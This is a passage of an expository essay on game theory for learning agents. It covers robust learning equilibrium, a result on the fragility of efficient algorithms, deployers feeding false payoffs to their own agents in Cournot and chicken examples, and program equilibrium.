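A more ambitious agreement would specify an algorithm that works in many games. *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (2012) requires the algorithms themselves to be in equilibrium in every game of a given class, and to recover if agents temporarily fail to follow them. The paper presents a family of algorithms that meet both requirements.

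Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, prove a limit on such agreements. They consider algorithms that observe only their own player's past actions and payoffs. Suppose one such algorithm, when every player uses it, leads to the highest combined payoff in every game where each group of players can affect someone outside the group. Then in at least one of those games, some player would earn more by switching to a different algorithm.

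Chicken makes it particularly easy to gain by switching away from the agreed algorithm. With Hutter's payoffs, that algorithm would lead both agents to swerve, and each would get 30. If one deployer instead uses an agent that always goes straight, the other agent learns to swerve because that is its better response, and the deployer who switched gets 40. Switching to an agent that always defects fails in Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, because the agreed algorithm would learn to defect against it.

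Even if the deployers could verify each other's algorithms, they might still lie to their own agents. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses users who enter false parameters into agents that learn on their behalf. In one example, two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and each earns 1/36 if both report their costs truthfully. A firm that understates its costs can earn up to 1/32, because its own agent produces more and its rival's agent responds by producing less. When both firms do this, each earns only 1/50. In another example, lying leaves both users better off.

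The same kind of lie works in chicken. Suppose both deployers have agreed to use naive learners, but one tells its agent that the payoff for a crash is 10 instead of −30. The agent then sees the payoffs of Hutter's prisoner's dilemma and learns to always go straight, while an opponent given the true payoffs learns to yield. The liar gets 40 and the honest deployer gets 0, compared with an average of 20 each if both are honest. If both lie, their agents end up crashing every round and each deployer gets −30. If the agreement covers only the algorithm, deciding what payoffs to tell the agents would therefore itself be a game of chicken between the deployers.

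Shah and Marden suggest that communication or coordination may make algorithms more robust, since an agent that sees only its own payoffs can't detect a deviator. Hutter cites earlier work on program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. In chicken, both deployers could submit a program that swerves if the other program is identical and goes straight if it isn't. Anyone who submitted something else would get at most 0 instead of 30, so neither deployer would gain by switching. But if two honest deployers submitted versions that differed by a single character, their agents would crash. Programs that swerved after a mismatch would avoid that crash, but a deployer could then get 40 by submitting a program that always went straight.
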